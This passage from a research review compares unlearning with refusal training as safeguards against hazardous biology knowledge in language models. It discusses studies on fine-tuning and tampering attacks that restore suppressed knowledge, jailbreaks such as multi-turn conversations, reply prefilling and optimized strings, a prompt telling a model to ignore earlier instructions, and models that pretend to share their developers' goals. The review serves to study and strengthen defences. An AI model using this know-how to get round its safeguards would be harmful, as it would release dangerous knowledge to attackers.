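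Researchers would have to remove the refusal direction and the unlearning direction separately and check how each removal affects both behaviors. Removing the unlearning direction should restore the knowledge in either case, but it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests only if refusal and unlearning share a mechanism. All the models should start from the same original, and after unlearning they should still write coherent text and refuse harmful requests. Researchers should train several versions independently with each method, and test a model that never learned the biology to measure how much of any gain comes from the test itself. They should grade written explanations as well as multiple-choice answers.

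## How well the safeguards survive tampering and further training

A safeguard that only suppresses knowledge could still be useful if undoing it took a lot of data, skill or computing power. Anyone who has a model's weights can alter its activations or train it further, which researchers call tampering. Customers of a fine-tuning service can do some of this too. Tampering experiments measure how much protection remains after such changes and provide evidence about whether the knowledge was removed.

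### Eight unlearning methods under eleven tests

Łucki and colleagues compared three safeguards on one model and found that a little harmless fine-tuning undid most of the effect of each. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested 65 unlearned models. They made 64 of these by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving eight versions per method at even intervals during training. Another group had released the remaining model.

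Three of the methods were gradient difference, RMU and circuit breaking. The other five were:

- RMU with latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the activations during training to bring the unwanted knowledge out, so that the model learns to withstand this
- representation noising (RepNoise), which pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise
- erasure of language memory (ELM), which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject
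- tampering attack resistance (TAR), which simulates further training by an attacker while the safeguard is still being built
- PullBack & proJect (PB&J), which looks for changes to the activations that do the most harm on the forget set and the least elsewhere.

Five of the eleven tests change only the input text, although finding that text can require access to the weights. The other six tamper with the model. Two perturb its internal representations, one deletes 15% of its weights, and three train it further on Wikipedia or on biology papers. The table shows the version of each method that best combined suppression with general ability. MT-Bench, a test of longer written replies, measures conversation quality, with a maximum score of 1.

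| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Gap recovered by best input text | Gap recovered by best tampering | MMLU | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | – | – | 64% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 4% | 93% | 52% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 18% | 70% | 59% | 0.68 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 18% | 84% | 60% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 2% | 88% | 59% | 0.71 |
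| ELM | 24% | 30% | 102% | 59% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 5% | 91% | 61% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 2% | 19% | 54% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 3% | 85% | 63% | 0.78 |

Circuit breaking had the best overall balance before the tests, but tampering recovered 91% of the gap. Only TAR resisted tampering, and that has little practical value because the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. Input text recovered far less, at most 30%. Some of that recovery may reflect better test-taking, since the best input text also raised the original model's score from 70% to 75%.

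Che and colleagues conclude that 16 steps of fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning. They say that no run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps with 400 examples, so the strongest recoveries may have taken more than 16 steps. Still, a single training step on 64 extracts from ordinary biology papers raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is over 300 extra correct answers, which the models could hardly have learned from one step on harmless text.

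### Why the matching statistics don't prove shared weaknesses

Che and colleagues also ran eleven tests on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that others had released. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with everything. In these tests, the researchers tried to make the models comply with harmful requests, and tampering defeated every safeguard.

For each group, the researchers made a table with one row per model and one column per test, showing how much each test had raised the model's score. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for combinations of columns that account for most of the differences between rows. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along component $i$, the first three components account for

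$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \lambda_3}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

of the total. This came to 89% for the unlearned models and 96% for the others. Che and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that different tests exploit unlearned models through related mechanisms.

The analyses of unlearned and refusal-trained models were separate, and each produced its own components, so they don't show that the two methods also share weaknesses. Among the unlearned models, the largest component separates fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other tests. Among the refusal-trained models, all eleven tests contribute to the largest component in the same direction, so it mostly reflects how easy a model is to break by any means.

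The analyses also measured success differently, as more correct answers on WMDP-Bio for attacks on unlearned models and as a higher score for complying with harmful requests for attacks on refusal-trained models. A model that answered harmful requests with wrong instructions could therefore fail the refusal test and still pass the unlearning test.

The second group's 96% is also less impressive because the group is so small. After subtracting each column's average, nine rows can vary along at most eight components, so any analysis like this will find that the top three cover much of the variation. Even the 65 unlearned models are mostly repeated snapshots of eight training runs. To show shared weaknesses, researchers would need to apply both measures to both groups and check whether the patterns found in one group predict failures in the other.

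The results suggest that even a company that never releases its weights can use fine-tuning as a tampering test to get a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might recover. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five input texts on 64 of the 65 unlearned models, and it did at least as well as an undisclosed input test from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them.

This worked less well for refusal training. Fine-tuning generally outdid the five single-message tests, but not a commercial test from Haize Labs that runs over a whole conversation and needs only a chat window. Che and colleagues didn't report that test on the unlearned models, so it is unclear whether those models would have resisted it better.

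### What prompts alone can recover

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested the same eight methods using only prompts. They assumed an attacker who can write prompts and see the model's answers and token probabilities, but can't change the model. They reworded WMDP-Bio questions in several ways without supplying the answers.

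Most rewordings made little difference, but one change to the prompts raised the score of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from around 30% to 57.3%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the 66.5% the model scores without unlearning. Scores barely changed for RMU, PB&J and circuit breaking, which also kept most of the model's general ability. The other four methods held up too, possibly in part because their models had lost more general ability.

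RMU does not robustly remove knowledge, although the researchers describe both it and TAR as doing so. A little harmless training is enough tampering to bring the answers back. Even without tampering, RMU's low score was partly due to the format of its replies. Only 40% of them began with one of the four answer letters, and about 40% of those were correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers scored all the other replies at 25%, as if they were guesses.

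When a model stays on a company's servers, the differences in how well the methods resist prompting may matter more than the fact that they all fail under fine-tuning. ELM and circuit breaking had almost the same balance of suppression and general ability in Che and colleagues' comparison, but in both studies prompts recovered much more suppressed knowledge from models trained with ELM. The prompt study included no refusal-trained model, so it doesn't show how much protection unlearning adds against ordinary users.

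### Restoring facts without teaching them

Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some of the forgotten facts, then test it on unrelated forgotten facts. This can show whether tampering restored knowledge or taught it. If unlearning works by a general block, the retraining can switch off the block and bring back the other facts too.

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama-3-8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The facts they tried to remove included the years of twentieth-century events, unrelated groups of MMLU subjects, and 785 WMDP questions, chosen by discarding those with overlapping content. In each case they retrained on 628 questions and tested on 157. They limited the main comparison to models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on knowledge they were meant to retain.

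For all three methods and all three sets of facts, the recovery rate was at least 88%. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the accuracy before unlearning. If the original model scored 70% after retraining and the unlearned model scored 30% before it, a rate of 88% would mean that retraining closed 79% of the gap. Most of the knowledge therefore came back, even allowing for a margin of error of up to 5.5 points on each score.

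Unlearning more forcefully didn't prevent recovery. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining still restored much of what the model was supposed to have forgotten. They often saw recovery even without the retain loss, so the pressure to preserve other abilities can't be the only reason that unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights.

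Results differed for facts learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birth years for invented people and then applied unlearning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing would give a rate of about 25%, so these two methods may have removed most of the birth years. A model that never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, which confirms that knowing some of the birth years does little to help predict the others.

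An earlier version of the study reported that these birthdays came back too. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared twice with different dates. Once they fixed this, the recovery mostly disappeared for those two methods. The corrected result is a reason to be cautious about benchmarks such as TOFU, which also fine-tune a model on invented facts before unlearning them, because methods may look more thorough there than they would on knowledge from pretraining.

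The test could miss facts that remain in the model if unlearning hid each one separately. To check this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, which left the knowledge in the first half intact. Unlearning cut accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%. Retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%, about the same as the 82% the model scored on birthdays it was meant to keep. This is only one artificial case, but the test did find knowledge that training had hidden separately for each person.

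The same test can also compare methods. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, an addition to an existing method lowered accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining.

### Refusal training in other open models

Refusal training is no more durable than unlearning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 openly released models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion weights each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra protection, including circuit breaking and TAR. In all nine tests, the attacker has full access to the weights. Eight of the tests fine-tune the model on either harmful or harmless data, and one perturbs its internal representations.

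The researchers tried 40 training settings for each combination of model and test. They kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored at least 0.74 on the test that made it most harmful. The model protected with TAR had a worst score 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before tampering, while the unprotected model scored 45%.

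In early experiments with larger models, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. Size alone did not make refusals durable, although both models are much smaller than the largest released models.

The limit on lost ability was important because, without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. The grader rewards convincing answers, but a model that has lost so much ability may no longer have the knowledge to be dangerous. The test is also of little use for comparing unlearning with refusal training, because Hossain and colleagues deliberately left out safeguards that rely on a model lacking knowledge.

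Trying many training settings is just as important when testing unlearning. Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers break the best ones within several hundred. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that, when enough learning rates were tried, none of the well-known unlearning methods tested prevented relearning on WMDP-Bio.

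Newer defences may hold up under one kind of further training but weaken under another. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, three passes through forget-set text raised an NPO model from 26% to 51% on WMDP-Bio, while a version with added protection stayed at 26%. With 60 text samples, the unprotected model scored 63% and the protected one 36%. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model can look robust when researchers retrain it on retained material, yet reproduce most of the forgotten content when they add forget-set text.

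### Models that never learned the material

Training on forget-set text can teach a model new knowledge as well as restore access to knowledge it already had, so these results need to be compared with those from a model that never had the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several such models with 6.9 billion weights each. A first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list based on the WMDP forget set. The stronger of their two approaches discarded all of these, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weaker one used a small classifier in the last phase of training to let harmless documents back in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

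O'Brien and colleagues also found a serious flaw in WMDP-Bio. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest option. A protected model that recovers to about that level might therefore have regained only this shortcut, not the facts. This weakens some of the evidence against NPO in Łucki and colleagues' study, where three of the tests left the NPO model between 45% and 48%, but the shortcut doesn't explain RMU's scores above 60%.

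To reduce the problem, O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. In a second version of the test, they showed the model no options and compared the probability it gave each answer separately. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version and did as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

The researchers then trained the models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this much better than models protected by circuit breaking, and for more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted in published tests. The contrast was clearest with benign fine-tuning, where training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. This would be expected if circuit breaking only suppresses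 knowledge that the filtered models lack. The Wikipedia result also provides a control that many earlier experiments lacked, since it shows that such training doesn't by itself raise scores in a model that never learned the subject.

The filtered models did worse in one test that perturbs activations. The perturbation raised their multiple-choice scores a good deal, but not their scores on a version of the test without answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice questions.

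How much protection this provides is uncertain. Someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run several thousand at little extra cost. Finding good training material may be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP and its data cost more than $200,000 to produce. The models were also weak by current standards. Without filtering, they scored only about 50% on the ordinary WMDP-Bio test, and they had not been trained as chatbots.

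Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's models, whose training data had been filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and found that the models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests. Their explanation is that scientific knowledge depends on precise facts from a small number of documents, while a willingness to comply does not. A filtered model may therefore try to answer a question about how a pathogen works even if it lacks the knowledge to do so.

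### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

Filtered models are still willing to answer hazardous questions, which becomes a problem when someone supplies the missing information. Doing so requires only ordinary access to the model and a copy of the text. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers, then tested each model with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about it. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract containing the answer was in the prompt.

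Circuit breaking has this advantage for the same reason it is fragile. It disrupts the processing of hazardous text, wherever the information comes from, while filtering only keeps facts out of the weights. The two methods can therefore make up for each other's weaknesses. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also made the model more resistant to perturbed activations and to prompts that include example questions and answers.

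None of the combinations survived fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract in the prompt. Fine-tuning presumably removed the block, and the abstract then supplied the facts. An attacker would need both the weights and the hazardous text to do this, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who has the text could often read it without the model's help.

The researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by training on false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and added the results to the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models guess, and that the models never formed a coherent false belief because the errors were invented separately for each document.

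### Slow relearning and missing knowledge

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model's lack of knowledge doesn't by itself guarantee that it will learn that knowledge slowly. They construct a simple model whose representations contain no information about the correct labels, but which learns the task in one training step.

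The reason is that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same outputs but respond differently to training. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in this way and then trained them on WMDP-Bio for 293 steps. These are the averages of three runs:

| Model | Held-out accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 42.7% |
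| Filtered | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 54.0% |

Rewriting removed more than half of the difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. It also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though the unfiltered model had lost no knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their suggestion that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering. The fastest filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one, results varied widely between runs, and 293 steps is very short compared with the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. The result also doesn't cast doubt on the finding about benign fine-tuning, which concerns what the model knows, not how fast it can learn.

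Other studies also find that the advantage of filtering varies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medical text as its unwanted subject and models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, undoing the filtering of whole documents took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a much smaller difference than in *Deep Ignorance*. Undoing the filtering of individual tokens took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size.

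Suppressing the unwanted subject during pretraining may work better than filtering. *DETER* (2026) describes a method that does this. At every model size tested, it made the subject more than twice as hard to teach by fine-tuning as either filtering alone or RMU did.

### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering means deciding what to leave out before training begins. Distillation can provide some of the same benefit afterwards by training one model, the student, to copy the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that copying an ignorant teacher prevents fast relearning only if the student starts from random weights. They then replaced the ignorant teacher with an ordinary unlearned model.

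This worked for gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on forget-set text. In each case the student relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a data-filtered model. The teacher may still have the knowledge in its weights, but the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs, so it can't learn the unwanted material if those outputs are uninformative about it.

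The student also inherits the teacher's flaws. In the arithmetic experiment, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8% on those it should have lost, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The student trained from the RMU teacher was correspondingly less resistant.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They call this UNDO. If $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model's weights and $N$ is random noise, the student starts from

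$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_u + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the original to discard and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it starts from scratch. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair more costly. At its strongest, UNDO matched a data-filtered model's resistance with 60% to 80% of the computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

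These results come from very small models and skills that were easy to separate. To test UNDO on hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning on both the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP, but it lowered MMLU scores by almost 5% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they did too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used. The idea is promising for developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones, but there is still little evidence that it removes hazardous knowledge at realistic scale.

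*DUET* (2026) later combined distillation and unlearning in another way, by training a student model to imitate a teacher model that was prompted to avoid the unwanted subject. When a prompt told the models to ignore earlier instructions, the student still avoided questions about Harry Potter, but the teacher did not. This test used only prompts, so it doesn't show whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

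Distillation might also reveal a difference between unlearning and ordinary refusal training, although Lee and colleagues did not test this. A refusal-trained model declines requests, but it may still predict the next word of a hazardous paper as well as before. A student that copied its predictions on such papers would learn their contents along with the refusals. An unlearned teacher predicts the same papers poorly, so even if both teachers still have the knowledge, only the refusal-trained one would pass much of it on.

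## What the comparison means for defence in depth

Defence in depth means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if they all fail at once. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning as a second safeguard behind refusal training. The argument is that refusal training sometimes fails and unlearning often still works when it does, so a model with both should give out hazardous knowledge less often than a model with only one.

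Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Jailbreaks and further training both get past refusals, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. The second premise is less secure, because safeguards that work in similar ways may fail under the same conditions.

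The argument also assumes that adding unlearning leaves the refusals as strong as before. Suppose refusal training alone fails on 10% of attempts, but unlearning weakens it so that it fails on 30%. Even if unlearning stopped half of those attempts, 15% would get through, up from 10%. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's guardrails may need some of the knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* raises the same worry about filtered models, which may lack the knowledge to recognise what they should refuse. Unlearning can also damage refusals as a side effect of the fine-tuning, which may be what happened to the IDK-AP version of Llama-3.

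### How often both fail

Let $p_A$ be the probability that refusal training fails on an attempt to extract hazardous knowledge, $p_B$ the probability that unlearning fails on the same attempt, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two failures. The probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09, so the probability is $0.01 + 0.09\rho$.

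| Correlation | Both fail | Unlearning fails, given that refusal has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The second premise is about how often unlearning holds when refusal has failed, which the last column shows. At a correlation of 0.5, unlearning still holds in 45% of those cases, which just about counts as "often". At a correlation of 1, it never does, so the developer gains no protection by adding it.

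People who recommend layering often multiply the layers' failure rates, which assumes the layers fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much protection a layer adds.

The correlation can mislead when the two failure rates differ. Suppose refusal training fails 10% of the time and unlearning fails 30% of the time. The correlation is highest, at about 0.51, when unlearning fails every time refusal training does. The pair then fails 10% of the time, so unlearning adds no protection beyond refusal training alone. With equal failure rates, a similar correlation meant that the second safeguard stopped nearly half of what got past the first. The rate in the last column of the table is easier to interpret.

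### Whether the knowledge is gone or blocked

If unlearning has removed the knowledge, someone who gets past the refusals finds nothing to extract. Then $p_B$ is zero, and the probability that both defences fail must also be zero. Li and colleagues promised this kind of removal, but the fine-tuning experiments show that RMU and most of the other thoroughly tested methods do not achieve it. Data-filtered models come closest, though O'Brien and colleagues found that even they can use hazardous facts that someone supplies in the prompt.

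The knowledge may instead still be in the weights, behind a barrier other than refusal. The best evidence for this is the ILU-RMU version of Llama-3, in which removing the refusal direction stopped the refusals but didn't bring back the missing answers. A jailbreak that only disables refusals would presumably leave such a barrier in place.

But different barriers can still fail together. A little further training can undo both refusal training and unlearning, just as one flood can stop two pumps of different designs. Reliability engineers have long studied this problem. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces it to Littlewood and Miller's model of how systems developed in different ways can fail together. It also cites a finding that when two language models from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often than not.

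The remaining possibility is that unlearning and refusal training rely on the same barrier. Unlearning then adds no second safeguard, but it may strengthen the existing one. A likely example is Ronchetti's Qwen model, which refused more after unlearning but kept nearly all the knowledge measured by multiple-choice questions. In the formula, $p_A$ fell while the correlation stayed close to 1. A developer who counted this as two layers and multiplied their failure rates would badly overestimate the protection.

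### Shared failure modes

Dung and Mai examine when safety techniques in general fail together. They start from the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which every safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

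They then consider seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which a technique might fail. One of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to teach models to refuse, among other things. They judge that five of the conditions threaten it:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals
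- narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general
- checking an answer is about as hard as producing it
- models generalise from their safety training in dangerous ways.

Dung and Mai don't analyse unlearning itself. The nearest technique they cover is representation engineering, which includes circuit breaking. In their table, only two of the conditions threaten it, pretence and dangerous generalisation, though their discussion later mentions only pretence. Both conditions also threaten learning from human feedback. On this analysis, circuit breaking would cover some of the weaknesses of feedback training, which is why Dung and Mai recommend interpretability-based methods like it as an additional layer. The two could still fail together.

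Dung and Mai's list of failure modes doesn't apply directly to hazardous knowledge, because it mostly concerns models that pursue goals of their own and has no entry for a person who deliberately trains a safeguard away. They also call a failure mode "shared" if each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing in that condition. This is a much weaker requirement than both failing on the same attempt, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. Their advice about priorities still applies, though. A technique whose failures differ from those of existing safeguards can be worth more than a somewhat more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

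### Attackers who adapt

Any single value of $\rho$ describes a particular mix of attempts, and attackers can change the mix. Suppose 95% of attackers only type prompts, and each safeguard independently fails against them 5% of the time. The other 5% can fine-tune the model, which always defeats both safeguards. Across all attackers, each safeguard fails 9.75% of the time and both fail together 5.2% of the time, so the correlation is about 0.49.

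That is close to the middle row of the table, but 5.2% is an average over two groups of attackers. Those who type prompts succeed 0.25% of the time, and those who fine-tune always succeed. If the share who can fine-tune rose to 20%, the joint failure rate would rise to about 20%, even though neither safeguard had changed. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

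*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured how much this matters for seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. They included filters for odd-looking text, probes that read the model's activations, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a separate guard model that screens prompts and replies. Unlearning was not among the seven. The attacker knew which safeguards were in place and could search for prompts using the model's token probabilities.

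The failure rate of the filter for improbable text depended on the attacker. The filter blocked every prompt that carried one known machine-generated string, but none of 100 fluent prompts from a search that took the filter into account.

Combining results from separate tests also overestimated the protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked six of the safeguards one at a time, leaving out the guard model, 47% of the harmful requests got past all six. When they attacked the six as a working system, 57% got through. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced that by only about seven percentage points. The guard model provided nearly all the protection in the full set. On its own it let through only 3% of requests, but that rose to 19% when a second language model rewrote the prompts.

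Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and that alone makes the failures of different safeguards coincide. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. The correlations between pairs of the six weaker safeguards, which were between 0.49 and 0.65, are therefore not strong evidence of shared weaknesses. A study of the correlation between refusal training and unlearning would also need to run the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards as a control.

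### Attacks that use only text

Unlearning is most likely to add protection against people who can only send prompts to a model on a company's server. Łucki and colleagues found that simple prompting methods did little against RMU, although Jang, Hossain and colleagues used similar methods to recover most of the missing knowledge from one model trained with ELM. Those studies measured the knowledge in unlearned models. Three others come closer to testing unlearning and refusal training together, because they add unlearning to models that already refuse, or compare it with further refusal training.

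*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines refusal training and unlearning in one loss. One part teaches the model to refuse even if its reply has already begun with harmful text, and the other applies the unlearning method NPO to the harmful answers. Comparing the refusal part alone with the full method gives an estimate of what unlearning adds. The table shows how often attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded. Attacks over several turns need only a chat window. Attacks that write the start of the model's reply need an interface that allows it, and attacks that use optimized text usually need the weights or token probabilities to find that text.

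| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training and NPO | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 48.9% | 21.3% |
| Attacker starts the reply | 54.7% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 33.8% |
| Optimized string of tokens | 30.7% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Optimized fluent text | 19.8% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

Adding NPO reduced the success rate of both kinds of optimized-text attack by about a third. It did little against multi-turn attacks, the easiest of these to carry out, and their success rate rose from 50.5% to 52.5% on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Zhao and colleagues describe NPO as weakening the model's harmful knowledge, but they measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, and stronger refusal would give the same result. Further training could have distinguished between these explanations, but their main experiments didn't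 include it.

Circuit breaking was much better than refusal training against attacks that used long conversations, and much worse when the attacker wrote the start of the reply. This difference is partly because the refusal training included replies with harmful openings. Still, safeguards with such different weaknesses are good candidates for combining.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, reverse the usual approach. The developer specifies what the model should keep, such as medicine, and training tries to make it forget everything else. The model generates its own text for the forget loss, which is

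$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, u\right] - T \log V,$$

where $u$ gives every possible text the same probability, $T$ is the length of the text and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The last term is constant, so the loss pushes the model towards choosing tokens at random. Ordinary training on medical questions counteracts this for medicine. When the model's output is close to random, software replaces it with a fixed refusal.

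The comparison used four small chat models that already refused most plainly worded harmful requests. Each figure is the share of harmful requests that succeeded when put into one of 20 jailbreak wordings, an attack that requires only chat access.

| Model | Medical training only | DPO refusal training | Ordinary unlearning | Exclusive Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.6% | 6.7% | 21.0% | 0.0% |
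| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.3% | 3.5% | 25.5% | 0.1% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 39.2% | 20.8% | 22.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 45.9% | 28.6% | 42.1% | 0.3% |

Ordinary unlearning, here gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful examples, stopped every plainly worded harmful request in the main set, but it was worse than DPO against jailbreaks on all four models. After examining the activations, Sasaki and colleagues suggest this is because unlearning affected the region where plainly worded harmful requests lie, while jailbreak wording moved some requests out of that region and closer to ordinary text. Refusal training can fail in the same way when a disguised request no longer looks harmful, so the two safeguards would fail together.

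Exclusive Unlearning avoids this by blocking nearly everything that doesn't resemble medicine, but this reduces the model's general ability. OLMo-2-7B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 0.4%, and its MMLU score fell from 44% to 23%. The method works much like a list of permitted subjects, so it could suit a medical assistant but not a general one.

The table also shows how easily other training can weaken the first layer. Jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B 18% of the time before any further training and 60% of the time after medical training alone.

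Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, investigated why jailbreaks still work after unlearning. They used a method called Eraser to make a model unlearn, then estimated which weights mattered most when it answered a jailbreak. In the middle layers, these weights hardly overlapped with those that mattered for plainly worded harmful requests, but in later layers the two sets converged. If that is right, unlearning had blocked the model's usual route to the harmful answer, and jailbreaks led it there by another route.

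Wang and colleagues' method repeatedly searches for prompts that still work against the current model, identifies the weights involved and trains those weights so that the model refuses. It also moves the model's activations closer to those of safe responses. They call this unlearning, but its objective is to make the model refuse, so in this report's terms it is closer to refusal training.

They tested it, along with several older methods, on two chat models that already had refusal training, using prompts from six jailbreak methods. The last column of the earlier table is the jailbreak success rate after the extra training divided by the rate before it. If every prompt that worked after the extra training had also worked before it, this ratio is the chance that the added safeguard fails once the original refusals have failed.

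| Added training | Llama-2-7B success rate | Added safeguard fails | Llama-3-8B success rate | Added safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | – | 16.4% | – |
| More refusal training (RSFT) | 15.2% | 72% | 15.1% | 92% |
| Eraser, based on gradient ascent | 14.8% | 70% | 15.9% | 97% |
| Safe Unlearning, similar to NPO | 13.5% | 64% | 15.7% | 95% |
| Circuit breaking | 11.2% | 53% | 14.8% | 90% |
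| CKU, unlearning in selected neurons | 8.2% | 39% | 14.1% | 86% |
| JPU | 4.4% | 21% | 12.2% | 74% |

On Llama-2, most of the unlearning methods stopped many of the jailbreaks that had got past the model's refusals. On Llama-3 they stopped very few, and two of them did slightly worse than additional refusal training. JPU had the lowest jailbreak success rates, but it trained on some of the 50 test requests, so its advantage may be smaller on new requests.

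None of these three studies is a good test of what unlearning was supposed to offer. They measure how often a model complies with harmful requests in general, but a model needs no rare knowledge to write something abusive or draft a fraudulent email, so forgetting facts can't prevent either. Missing facts would matter for detailed questions about pathogens, but nobody has yet reported how often unlearning still works on those questions after a jailbreak has defeated the same model's refusals.

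### Fine-tuning services

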